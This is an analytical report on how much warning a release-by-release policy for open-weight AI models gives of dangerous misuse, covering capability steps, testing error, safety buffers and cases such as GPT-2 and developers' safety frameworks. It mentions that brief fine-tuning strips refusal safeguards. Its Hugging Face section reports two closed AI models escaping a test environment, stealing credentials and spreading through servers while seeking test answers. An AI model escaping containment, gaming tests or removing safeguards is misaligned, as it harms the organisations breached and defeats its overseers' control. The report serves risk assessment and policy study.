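# How much warning of misuse an open-weight release policy gives: release frequency, capability steps and the precision of testing

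## What a release-by-release policy is and what counts as warning

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numerical parameters it acquires in training that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model. Publication has large benefits because researchers can inspect the model, and firms can adapt it and run it on their own machines. But people who want to do harm can also use the model's capabilities, and nobody can recall the copies.

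Some developers and governments judge each open-weight model as it comes. They release it if it looks safe, and they expect to stop when one does not. This *release-by-release policy* sets no stopping point in advance, so it works only if they notice in time that the models are becoming dangerous. How much warning they get depends on how far capability rises between releases, how often releases come, and how precisely and promptly anyone can test for dangerous capabilities.

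### What a developer gives up with the weights

A company that keeps its weights private runs the model on its own servers, and users reach it through a website or an API, which lets other programs send requests. The company can filter those requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and repair faults, but it can do none of this for a copy that someone else runs. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This makes little difference to misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model and change its behaviour.

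A content filter is separate software around the model, and whoever runs a copy can leave it out. A habit of refusing harmful requests is in the weights themselves, and removing it takes some further training, known as fine-tuning. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that fine-tuning on dozens of examples can undo current safeguards of this kind within minutes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, add that an attacker can prompt the model to write the examples. Running and retraining the largest models takes serious computing power and skill, but once one capable team has removed the safeguards and posted the result, everyone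 else can download it.

Filtering harmful material out of the training data is a longer-lasting defence, because the model never learns the material and an attacker has less to recover. AISI, with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. However, Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user provides.

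A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after releasing it. It can close the download page, which AISI thinks may slow the spread, but existing copies keep working. Releasing a dangerous model is therefore a much more serious mistake than withholding a safe one, because it is permanent. A developer that withholds a safe model loses some months of benefit but can still release it at any time.

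### Safe to release now, perhaps dangerous later

A release-by-release policy rests on the view that today's open models are safe enough to publish but that a later one may not be. People with quite different interests agree on at least the first point. *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026) calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, a company better known for its warnings about AI. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute think tank, would have American laboratories publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation, in return for some protection from antitrust law.

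Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* is the fullest statement by a developer of a release-by-release policy. The company proposes to choose, at each step, the most open option that the evidence supports, and to use each release to inform the next. It had just published two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, and the paper describes how it made that decision. Its staff tested the models for dangerous knowledge and skills, and four outside organisations also probed them. The company then tested versions it had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, and found them comparable to open-weight models already in circulation. It concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk.

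That conclusion rests on a *post-AI baseline*, which compares the new model with the models people can already get. A *pre-AI baseline* would compare it with a world without modern AI, and the same model might look much riskier. The choice of baseline matters over a series of releases because small increases in marginal risk can add up to substantial ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions.

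A developer can test whether a model is safe to release now. When it adds that later models may be dangerous, it is promising to stop at an unspecified point, and that promise is empty unless something signals that the point has been reached. Without such a signal, each new model will look much like the previous one, which did no visible harm, and the developer will release it. Thinking Machines openly says that it has not yet settled which changes in capability should pause the process, and that it will publish stop conditions later.

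Other developers have written more detailed policies. Tse and colleagues sort models into a green zone for full release, a yellow zone for restricted or staged release, and a red zone in which release stops. Inc. Russia describes a three-level policy published in December 2026 by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that did much to popularise open-weight releases. DeepSeek may release a model after standard checks if it is weaker than the leading open models in a given risk area. A model that matches or beats them but trails the best closed systems needs a further assessment and approval from an internal ethics committee. If a model equals the best closed systems in even one dangerous area, DeepSeek requires proof of a sufficient safety margin before publishing its weights.

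This is more definite than a promise to stop, but the levels are relative to what others have built, so the capability allowed in a routine release rises as other firms publish stronger open models. Somebody also has to place each model on the right level before the weights are released, which again raises the question of how they would know which level is right.

### Three kinds of sign

One possible warning is a failed test before release, when the developer finds a dangerous capability in the finished model and withholds the weights. This is the only warning that can stop the release of the model it concerns. Its value depends on whether the testers measured what an outsider could get out of the weights, which may be much more than the model does as shipped. The capability a determined user could extract beyond the test result is the test's *under-elicitation*. Tse and colleagues argue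 that question-and-answer testing gives only a lower bound on the worst case, and they want developers to try malicious fine-tuning on their own models before deciding whether to release them. DeepSeek plans a similar step, testing models it may offer for download with the protections of its online service switched off, according to Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026).

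A trend fitted to measurements of successive models can give warning of a model that does not exist yet, which leaves time to prepare for it or to decide against publishing it. It gives no advance warning about the models used to fit it, and the forecast can be wrong. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, was doubling every 4.7 months. Two closed models it tested soon afterwards, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, performed well above that trend. AISI had never offered the trend as a prediction, but anyone who used it as one would have underestimated both models.

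Misuse after release is the most persuasive warning sign, but it comes last. Once criminals have used a model to break into a company, no one needs to argue about whether a test was realistic. By then the weights are public, and the discovery can only inform the next decision. Misuse is also easy to miss, because a developer cannot observe copies on other people's machines. It has to rely on indirect evidence, such as abuse of comparable hosted models or modified versions that people post publicly. A year without reported misuse is therefore weak evidence that a release was safe.

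Closed models can provide every kind of sign before open-weight models catch up. The *open-closed lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Much of the disagreement over release-by-release policies is about how far to rely on this lag.

### GPT-2, an early case

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) calls OpenAI's 2019 release of the language model GPT-2 the canonical example of time as a policy instrument. OpenAI had built the model in four sizes and feared misuse of the larger ones, so it staggered their release to allow time for risk analysis, VentureBeat reported. It published the version with 124 million parameters in February, the 355-million version in May and the 774-million version in August. Between releases, outside partners studied the model, including the full-size version that the public did not yet have. OpenAI said in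 August that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could still change its plans, but neither did. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". A survey had also given the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the previous version, and this gain was small enough to make OpenAI more inclined to publish. OpenAI was learning from small versions about a large one that it had already built and could test, whereas a developer that publishes its best open model today usually learns about a successor that it has yet to train. Staged release now tends to mean widening access to one finished model. Z.AI's GLM-5.3, for example, went first to vetted security partners, then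 to a broader public through an API, and only then out as weights.

### Whose releases count

GPT-2 also shows the limits of one company's restraint. Six months after the first announcement, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some also held back their largest versions, but nothing obliged them to. Özcan and colleagues describe the same situation in 2025, in which one company can release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish.

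For public safety, the series that matters is all developers' open models, in order of release. One firm may publish twice a year in small, careful increments while ten others also release models, and its record can't be used to predict how much more capable a rival's next model will be. If that firm stops, the others' releases will continue. A government that wants warning has to watch all developers for the first open model that crosses the threshold for dangerous misuse.

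### The quantities that set the warning time

Releasing open-weight models one at a time is like loading boxes onto a shelf of unknown strength and gluing each one in place, so that no box can be taken off.

The *danger threshold* is the capability level at which open release would cause unacceptable harm. Nobody knows exactly where it is, and it may change over time. Tse and colleagues argue that whether a capability is tolerable depends on how well society can absorb the harm at the time, so better-defended computer systems would raise the threshold.

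The *capability step* is the rise in a stated measure of capability from one release to the next. The *release interval* is the time between those releases. A large step can also occur between versions of a model that share a name. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI received completed a simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the earlier version.

*Test resolution* is the smallest difference in dangerous capability that an evaluation can reliably detect. A bathroom scale that rounds to the nearest kilogram, for example, will not register the weight of one more paperback. *Evaluation delay* is the time from a model's availability to a usable result on its dangerous capabilities, including any wait for the next scheduled test. Under-elicitation is a separate fault, in which testing fails to draw out a model's full capabilities and so consistently underestimates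 them.

A *safety buffer* is the gap between the danger threshold and the lower level at which the developer sets its alert. Similarly, a careful person loading a shelf that should hold 50 kilograms might stop at 40, leaving a buffer of 10.

*Warning time* is the time from a usable sign that the threshold is near to the release that crosses it. If the sag becomes visible on Monday and the box that will cause the collapse is due on Thursday, the loader has three days' warning. If nobody measures the sag until Friday, the warning time is minus one day, and the measurement can only be used to explain the collapse.

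### Three measures of capability

A capability step has no size until someone chooses a scale, and three scales come up repeatedly in the evidence on open-weight models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score per model that rises as the model does better on harder tests. The ECI measures general capability, so it cannot show how dangerous a model is. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also warns that equal steps on such a score may not reflect equal steps in what a model can do.

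The Last Ones (TLO) is a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms, so even a perfect result cannot show that the model could break into a well-defended organisation.

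*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It scores how far a model gets through 16 graded capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so the benchmark does not measure whether the model could find the flaw by itself.

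## How step size, release interval and test error set the warning time

A short formula connects the quantities defined above. It comes from an illustrative model made for this report, not from a published source, and its numbers are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The formula still shows which quantities matter most. It implies that releasing models more often makes the warning more dependable but does not lengthen it on average.

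### Building the formula

Suppose that a dangerous capability grows steadily at *g* points a month on some scale, and that a new open-weight model ships every *t* months. Each release then improves on the last by a step of

*s* = *g* × *t*

At 14 points a year, yearly releases come in steps of 14 points and quarterly releases in steps of 3.5.

The safety buffer is *B* points wide, and the levels between the alert and the danger threshold form an alert zone. A model in this zone is below the danger threshold but close enough that the developer should stop and think before building a more capable one.

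Tests that understate capability narrow this zone. If they read *e* points too low, a model must be *e* points past the alert level before its score triggers the alert, so the working width of the zone is *B* − *e*. With a buffer of 4 points and an error of 3, the working width is one point.

If releases are equally likely to fall at any point on the capability scale, the average number that land in the alert zone is the width of the zone divided by the capability step between releases, or (*B* − *e*)/*s*. When the steps are small, several releases land in the zone before capability reaches the danger threshold. When a step is larger than the zone, a release may skip it entirely.

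Each release in the zone is worth one release interval of warning, so the average time from the first alert to the release that crosses the threshold is *t* × (*B* − *e*)/*s*. Since *s* is *g* × *t*, this simplifies to (*B* − *e*)/*g*. If test results arrive *d* months after each release, the developer loses those months too:

average warning time = (*B* − *e*)/*g* − *d*

The release interval does not affect the average warning time. Infrequent releases delay the warning, because a model in the alert zone may not appear until months after the developer could have built one. But they also delay the first model over the threshold by the same amount on average.

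The interval does affect the chance of getting any warning at all. When a step is larger than the working width of the zone, a release can jump over it, and the chance of this is

1 − (*B* − *e*)/*s*

The first model to set off the alert has then already crossed the threshold. When steps are no larger than *B* − *e*, at least one release always lands in the zone.

### Worked cases

The table assumes growth of 14 points a year and a buffer of 4 points. Percentages show how likely each warning time is.

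| Release schedule and tests | Possible warning times | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, perfect tests | none (71%) or 12 months (29%) | 3.4 months |
| Quarterly, perfect tests | 3 months (86%) or 6 months (14%) | 3.4 months |
| Monthly, perfect tests | 3 months (57%) or 4 months (43%) | 3.4 months |
| Quarterly, scores 3 points too low | none (71%) or 3 months (29%) | 0.9 months |
| Quarterly, results 2 months late | 1 month (86%) or 4 months (14%) | 1.4 months |
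| Quarterly, both faults | −2 months (71%) or 1 month (29%) | −1.1 months |

With perfect tests, the three schedules give the developer the same average warning time, but some are less reliable than others. Yearly releases usually give no warning and occasionally give a whole year, while quarterly releases always give at least three months.

Whether frequent or infrequent releases are better depends on what people need the time for. If the only response is to withhold the next model, frequent releases are clearly better, because a developer can decide that in a day and any warning is enough. But if hospitals and power companies need six months to repair their software before a dangerous model appears, quarterly releases give them that long only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for yearly releases, and monthly releases never do. Even a 29% chance is too low to rely on, so the sensible remedy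 is a larger buffer.

Test error can cancel the benefit of frequent releases. When scores are 3 points too low, a developer that releases quarterly gets no warning 71% of the time, as often as a yearly developer with perfect tests. It also never gets the full year of warning that the yearly developer occasionally does.

Delay in getting test results has a simpler effect, because it shortens the warning by the same number of months in every case. The problem is worse when the delay exceeds the release interval. A developer that releases a model every month and waits two months for results will publish the next model before it has the results for the last one, and a third will be due on the day they arrive, so the developer can't use one model's results to decide whether to release the next. It would have to release less often, to match the pace of its tests, or rely on older results and enlarge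 the buffer to compensate.

### How large a buffer developers have set

The formula can also give the buffer a developer needs. The buffer must be at least one step plus the test error to guarantee that at least one release lands in the alert zone. If scores are 3 points too low, that minimum is 6.5 points for quarterly releases and 17 for yearly ones. If results also take two months, a quarterly developer needs two releases in the zone to guarantee three months of usable warning, which requires a buffer of 10 points.

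With a buffer, a developer that stops at the alert gives up models that would have been safe to publish. At 14 points a year, a 10-point buffer represents almost nine months of progress. Both this loss and commercial competition give developers reason to keep the buffer small.

Several companies have adopted *capability thresholds*, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes as capabilities specified in advance at which a developer considers extra safety measures necessary. It notes that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk. A company with such a threshold also has to choose a safety buffer, which is how far below the threshold it will issue a warning.

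The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) set out when the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, a measure of progress that treats better training methods as additional computing power. It aimed for a sixfold buffer so that training could continue safely during the tests.

Suppose a model is slightly more than a factor of six below the threshold, so a test just fails to set off the alert. The next test comes after a fourfold increase, when the model is still a factor of about 1.5 below the threshold. In the formula's terms, Anthropic had made *B* larger than *s* and kept the difference to cover *d*, the delay in getting results.

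Anthropic also had to turn the buffer into a test that people could run. For autonomous capabilities, such as a model's ability to acquire money and copy itself to other computers, it listed five example tasks that would each take an expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and the alert went off if it passed half the tasks. Both rules make the alert go off early. The first allows for under-elicitation, because a model that succeeds one time in ten can probably be improved without much difficulty.

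The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, announced in May 2024, set out a similar scheme for giving notice before a model reached a "critical capability level" (Google DeepMind, 2024). The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It wanted to be confident that a model would set off the alert before it was within a sixfold increase, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level, so the buffer was the same size as the testing interval. This ensures one test within that buffer, but in the worst case the test would come when the model had almost reached the critical level, leaving almost no room for delay or error.

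Both companies have since dropped the fixed numbers. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company replaced the sixfold buffer with a more general requirement in October 2024. Testers would now try to match the effort of a likely attacker and informally estimate how further development would change the results. Anthropic still thought a precise buffer was worth aiming for, but judged the science of evaluation too immature to support one.

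At the same time Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval for comprehensive testing from three months of fine-tuning and similar improvements to six, while keeping the fourfold compute trigger. It had found that the shorter schedule pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. This suggests that *t*, *e* and *d* are not independent, although the simple model treats them as if they were. The same people do all the testing, and they may do it less well if they do it twice as often.

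The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps a buffer but does not state its size. An alert should go off when a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If progress speeds up so much that the buffer is no longer adequate, the company may test more often or move the alert. Both adjustments are sensible, since a higher *g* shortens the warning unless *B* grows with it, but outsiders cannot check the buffer without knowing its size. Google DeepMind may also still publish the weights of a model that reaches the critical level, because it can accept a lower level of security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks.

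Many companies have not fixed how often they will test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven of the twelve scored 10% or less for their commitments on how often to test. Anthropic got full marks for specifying both a period and an amount of compute, and the South Korean company Naver scored 90% for promising tests every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold. The scores measure only written commitments, so a company with a low score may test more often than it has promised.

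Under these schemes, unlike a release-by-release policy for open weights, Anthropic and Google DeepMind can test a model while they are still developing it, so they can shorten the interval between tests without publishing anything. Under steady growth, their average warning before the model in the laboratory reaches the threshold is (*B* − *e*)/*g* − *d* minus half the testing interval, so more frequent tests lengthen the warning. Outsiders who see a model only when it ships cannot do this, and for them the release interval cancels out as before.

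### Random error

So far we have considered only a constant error in the scores, but scores also vary by chance. A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, and a different set of problems would have given a different score. The standard error, σ, is the typical size of this variation in one model's score.

If two releases' scores each have a standard error of σ and their errors are independent, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √2 × σ, or about 1.4σ. By convention, testers treat a difference as real when it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, so they can detect a difference between two releases only if the scores are more than about 2.8σ apart.

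With σ = 1.5 points, the two scores must be 4.2 points apart to differ significantly. Testers comparing consecutive quarterly releases, with a step of 3.5 points, would find a significant difference only a little over a third of the time. They would almost always detect a yearly step of 14 points. Even a true difference of 4.2 points (2.8σ) would be significant in only half of comparisons, because chance is as likely to shrink the measured difference as to enlarge it. To detect a difference four times out of five, testers need a true gap of about 4σ, or 6 points here. So when a developer reports no significant change since its previous model, the step may just have been too small for the test to detect.

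Comparing a model with a fixed alert level works better, since only one of the two numbers is uncertain. Suppose a developer tests each model before release and withholds it if the score reaches the alert. The buffer is 4 points and σ is again 1.5. A model exactly at the danger threshold ought to fail this test, and the chance that it passes depends heavily on under-elicitation:

| Scores too low by | Chance that a model at the threshold passes |
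|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.4% |
| 3 points | 25% |
| 5 points | 75% |

In the first row, the model's score would have to fall 4 points below its true level by chance to land below the alert, which is 2.7 standard errors and very unlikely. In the second row, a drop of 1 point is enough. In the last row, the average score is already below the alert, so the model fails only if it scores unusually high.

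Repeating the test and averaging the results helps only if the buffer is larger than the under-elicitation, *e*. Four times as many independent runs would halve σ. If scores are 3 points too low, this cuts the chance of passing from 25% to 9%. If they are 5 points too low, it raises the chance from 75% to 91%, because averaging reduces the random error but leaves the scores too low. No developer knows *e* exactly, so developers should spend some of their effort on getting more out of the model instead of repeating the same test. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper limit on what a generative model can do.

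Random error also causes false alarms. A model one point below the alert level, tested without under-elicitation, has a 25% chance of triggering the alert. Each false alarm causes only a delay, but a developer that has had several may be tempted to raise the alert level.

### What small steps change near the threshold

Small steps put more models close to the threshold, where a test is most likely to misclassify them. A large step tends to carry the model so far past the threshold that even a mediocre test catches it. In the example above, an average of 0.3 releases fall within 2 points of the threshold on a yearly schedule, 1.1 on a quarterly schedule and 3.4 on a monthly one. When scores are 3 points too low, as in the middle row of the second table, the first model to cross the threshold still passes the test about 2% of the time with yearly releases, 6% with quarterly releases and 15%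 with monthly ones, averaged over all the places where it might land.

The advantage of small steps appears when testing fails completely. A developer might test a model that refuses harmful requests and forget that users will remove the refusals. The first model over the threshold will exceed it by half a step on average, which is 7 points with yearly releases and 1.75 with quarterly ones. At worst it will exceed it by a full step, which is 14 points or 3.5. If someone notices misuse of the quarterly model before its successor ships, the developer can stop after a smaller mistake. If nobody notices, the next release adds another 3.5 points, and within a year the quarterly developer has published models about as dangerous as the yearly one would have.

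Small steps help a developer most when it has poor tests but learns quickly of misuse, and much less when it has good tests but knows little about what happens to its models after release.

### Where the model fails

Real capability steps are uneven, which can remove the warning even when the yearly gain is unchanged. Suppose a developer still ships quarterly and gains 14 points a year, but in three steps of 1 point and one of 11. With a 4-point buffer and perfect tests, equal steps always gave at least three months of warning. The uneven steps give none half the time, although the average warning is still 3.4 months. The threshold is most likely to fall within the large step, because that step covers 11 of the 14 points. A buffer sized to the typical step is therefore too small for the step most likely to cross the threshold.

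The model also assumes that the developer knows where the threshold is. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) recommends generous safety margins, partly because estimates of rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. A mistake about the threshold has the same effect as a test error. If the developer places it 3 points too high, a 4-point buffer shrinks to one point, and if the tests also read 3 points too low, the alert will go off 2 points after the true threshold. Many companies have no definite threshold. Stelling and colleagues gave eight of the twelve companies 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds, and most used vague terms such as "meaningful uplift".

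The threshold may also move. If better defences raise it and the developer raises the alert by the same amount, the warning gets longer. But if a developer sets the threshold relative to rival models, as DeepSeek does with its levels, it may rise as fast as capability, in which case no model will reach the alert. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic tried to prevent this by using a pre-AI baseline, on the grounds that another company's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

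With several developers, one company's warning time may be a poor guide to how much warning the public gets. Suppose a rival is 4 points ahead. At 14 points a year, that is a lead of 3.4 months, the same as the average warning in the examples above. The rival may therefore publish a dangerous model at about the time the more careful company gets its first alert. The careful company can use the rival's models as an early sign, but only if someone tests them promptly. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and gives the limits of one company's restraint as a reason.

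Releasing more often could also make capability rise faster, because developers learn from one another's open models and build on them. If a change from yearly to quarterly releases raised growth from 14 to 20 points a year, the average warning would fall from 3.4 months to 2.4. Each quarterly step would be 5 points instead of 3.5. A 5-point step exceeds the 4-point buffer, so one time in five there would be no warning.

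## The case that frequent small releases give real warning

According to the arithmetic above, small steps help most when tests are poor but people learn of misuse quickly. Supporters of frequent open releases think both conditions hold in practice. They expect laboratories to miss some of what a model can do and the public to find it, so they want the public to start with models too weak to do much damage.

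The case has to be pieced together from several sources. OpenAI has written about releasing AI gradually. Technology companies have written about the value of many testers and well-equipped defenders, and academics and officials about how to judge the risk of a release.

### More testers than any laboratory has

An open-weight release gives a model to far more people than any developer could hire to test it. Some of them will try prompts, tools or further training that the developer's staff never considered. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatories including Meta and Microsoft, argues that letting more people test models and fix their weaknesses could make AI safer. In the formula's terms, many outside testers reduce under-elicitation. Outsiders can do more of this work with weights than through an API, because they can retrain the model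 and examine its internals.

Outsiders' findings and evidence of misuse both come too late for the model they concern. Someone also has to report them, and although researchers who discover a dangerous capability will usually publish it, criminals have good reason to hide it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that companies hosting open models could help with monitoring because they know which models they are running, but this would not cover copies on private machines.

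### Whether iterative deployment carries over to weights

OpenAI calls gradual release *iterative deployment*. The company argued in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition to highly capable AI is better than a sudden one because people and institutions have time to adapt. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that if progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. In a comment to the US government, OpenAI (2024) claimed to have seen the benefits "across both product releases and weight releases".

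The argument is that frequent small releases let society get used to AI in manageable steps, and let the developer learn how people misuse its system and correct it. Open-weight releases keep the first benefit but lose most of the second. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it chose an API partly because it could not adjust access to an open model that turned out to have harmful uses. Later it worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI told the government that this would have been impossible with open weights, since the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware.

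OpenAI therefore did more testing before it published weights again, with its gpt-oss models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other open and closed models. Such a test can replace some of the feedback a hosted service would provide, but only for forms of misuse the researchers think of.

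OpenAI now says it was cautious with GPT-2 in 2019 because it believed powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy research, disagrees. He argues that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. If he is right, iterative deployment originally included holding back the strongest model while people studied weaker ones, which is more cautious than publishing each model as soon as it is ready.

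### Weak misuse before strong misuse

Supporters also expect misuse to begin small. Many people would like to commit fraud or break into computers, but most of them lack the skill to do it well. If they get a mediocre model first, their failed intrusions and clumsy scams will alert everyone else before a stronger model arrives.

One contributor to an online forum takes this further, claiming that continuous open releases are reassuring because bad actors will try to misuse them, and the resulting incidents will frighten governments into acting. The contributor argues that a closed model, by contrast, can become dangerous without anyone testing how much harm it could do. The post gives no data on how often people notice misuse. Its argument is about existential risk, so it could be right even if hospitals and power companies suffer serious attacks before governments react. The contributor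 also concedes that open models may be too far behind closed ones to provide even this warning.

Early signs of the kind supporters expect do occur. Z.AI released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. By 25 June, a security consultant had told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round its safeguards (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). This sign came quickly, but forum talk is evidence of interest, not of a successful attack.

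Weak actors don't necessarily come first, either. The hackers whom OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted worked for states, and the companies could find them because the hackers were using a hosted service. Experts are likely to get more out of the same model than amateurs, and to hide their misuse better. Suppose experts can extract 5 points more capability from any model. If open models improve by 14 points a year, experts will reach each level of misuse about four months before amateurs. With quarterly releases, the visible misuse by amateurs will then come more than one release after the hidden misuse by experts.

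The signatories of the Nvidia letter want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Such a rule avoids restrictions based on speculation, but it gives no warning before the first harm that someone can demonstrate.

### Avoiding one large jump

Withholding a model may not keep its capabilities out of circulation for long. In its comment to the government, OpenAI predicted that today's most advanced capabilities would eventually become widely available as computing power became easier to get and knowledge of the methods spread. Supporters of frequent open releases infer that a long pause only delays problems and lets them build up. If capability grows by 14 points a year and nobody publishes weights for two years, the next open model could be 28 points stronger than the last. Eight quarterly releases would have split that increase into steps of 3.5 points, with a chance to learn from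 each.

That comparison leaves out the public's experience with the withheld models. People use closed models through websites and APIs for months before an open model catches up. The gap was 4 to 7 months for the recent models in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. A pause in open releases would still produce a large jump in what people can do without supervision, but defenders and officials would already have seen most of the capabilities.

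Smaller steps also do little good until models are close enough to the danger threshold that an ordinary step could cross it. A 14-point step that ends below the threshold causes no more harm than four smaller ones. Once models are that close, smaller steps mainly help developers with unreliable tests, who are also the most likely to publish a dangerous model by mistake.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted in 2023 that the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment could shift, for example if deployment empowered malicious actors. *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* quotes his statement that OpenAI would then "significantly change our plans". With open weights, such a change could affect only later releases.

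### Defenders and the Hugging Face breach

People who protect computer systems can also use open models. The signatories of the Nvidia letter argue that if attackers have advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Better defences would raise the danger threshold.

Supporters' best-known example comes from Hugging Face, which hosts a large public library of AI models. In July 2026 an AI system broke into its servers through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's own AI-assisted monitoring detected the attack. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff then tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on the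 company's own machines, and it helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct the attack in hours rather than the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the stolen credentials and other sensitive data inside the company.

Hugging Face did not yet know which model had attacked it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), OpenAI soon announced that the attackers were two of its own closed models, which had escaped from a test environment and were looking for the test answers. The open-weight model was therefore used only for defence.

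People disagree about how much this proves. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Clem Delangue, head of Hugging Face, thinks the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, calls this overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. SaferAI had also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was given, so an attacker can get the same help from it just as easily as Hugging Face did.

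The incident supports a narrower claim than Delangue's. GLM-5.2 made the investigation faster, but Hugging Face had detected the intrusion before the log analysis began. A closed provider could have met part of the need by giving vetted security teams a version that does not refuse such work, although the data would then have left Hugging Face's own systems. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommends that defenders choose and prepare a model they can run themselves before an attack.

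Better defences lengthen the warning only if people install them quickly. Suppose new defences raise the danger threshold by 3 points a year while open models gain 14. The gap then shrinks by 11 points a year, so a 4-point buffer gives an average of 4.4 months of warning, instead of the 3.4 months it would give with a fixed threshold. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.AI delayed the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. If hospitals change as slowly as Papadatos describes, two weeks would not help them much.

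### Judging each release by its marginal risk

Supporters need a way to decide whether a particular release is acceptable. The most developed method comes from Kapoor and colleagues, who ask how much a model adds to the risk that society already faces from closed models and older technology such as web search. They call this addition the *marginal risk*. Their method has six steps, which they worked through in early 2024 for AI that searches software for security flaws:

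| Step | Their answer for automated flaw-finding |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states use AI to find flaws they can exploit |
| Assess the existing risk | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one usable flaw |
| Assess existing defences | Defenders can run the same tools first, pay outsiders to report flaws and use several layers of protection |
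| Look for evidence of marginal risk | They knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with open models |
| Ask how easily society can defend against the new risk | AI can also help defenders find flaws and spot attacks in progress |
| State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and stronger models do not greatly favour attackers |

They concluded that the marginal risk from this use was low. They used the same method to assess sexual images of real people made without their consent and reached the opposite conclusion, because open models had already caused clear harm and plausible defences were hard to find.

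The method requires people to state exactly which threat they mean and what they are comparing it with. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete, but they noted that the studies might still be right. A lack of evidence of marginal risk does not show that the risk is low, although it is easy to read it that way when a release is due.

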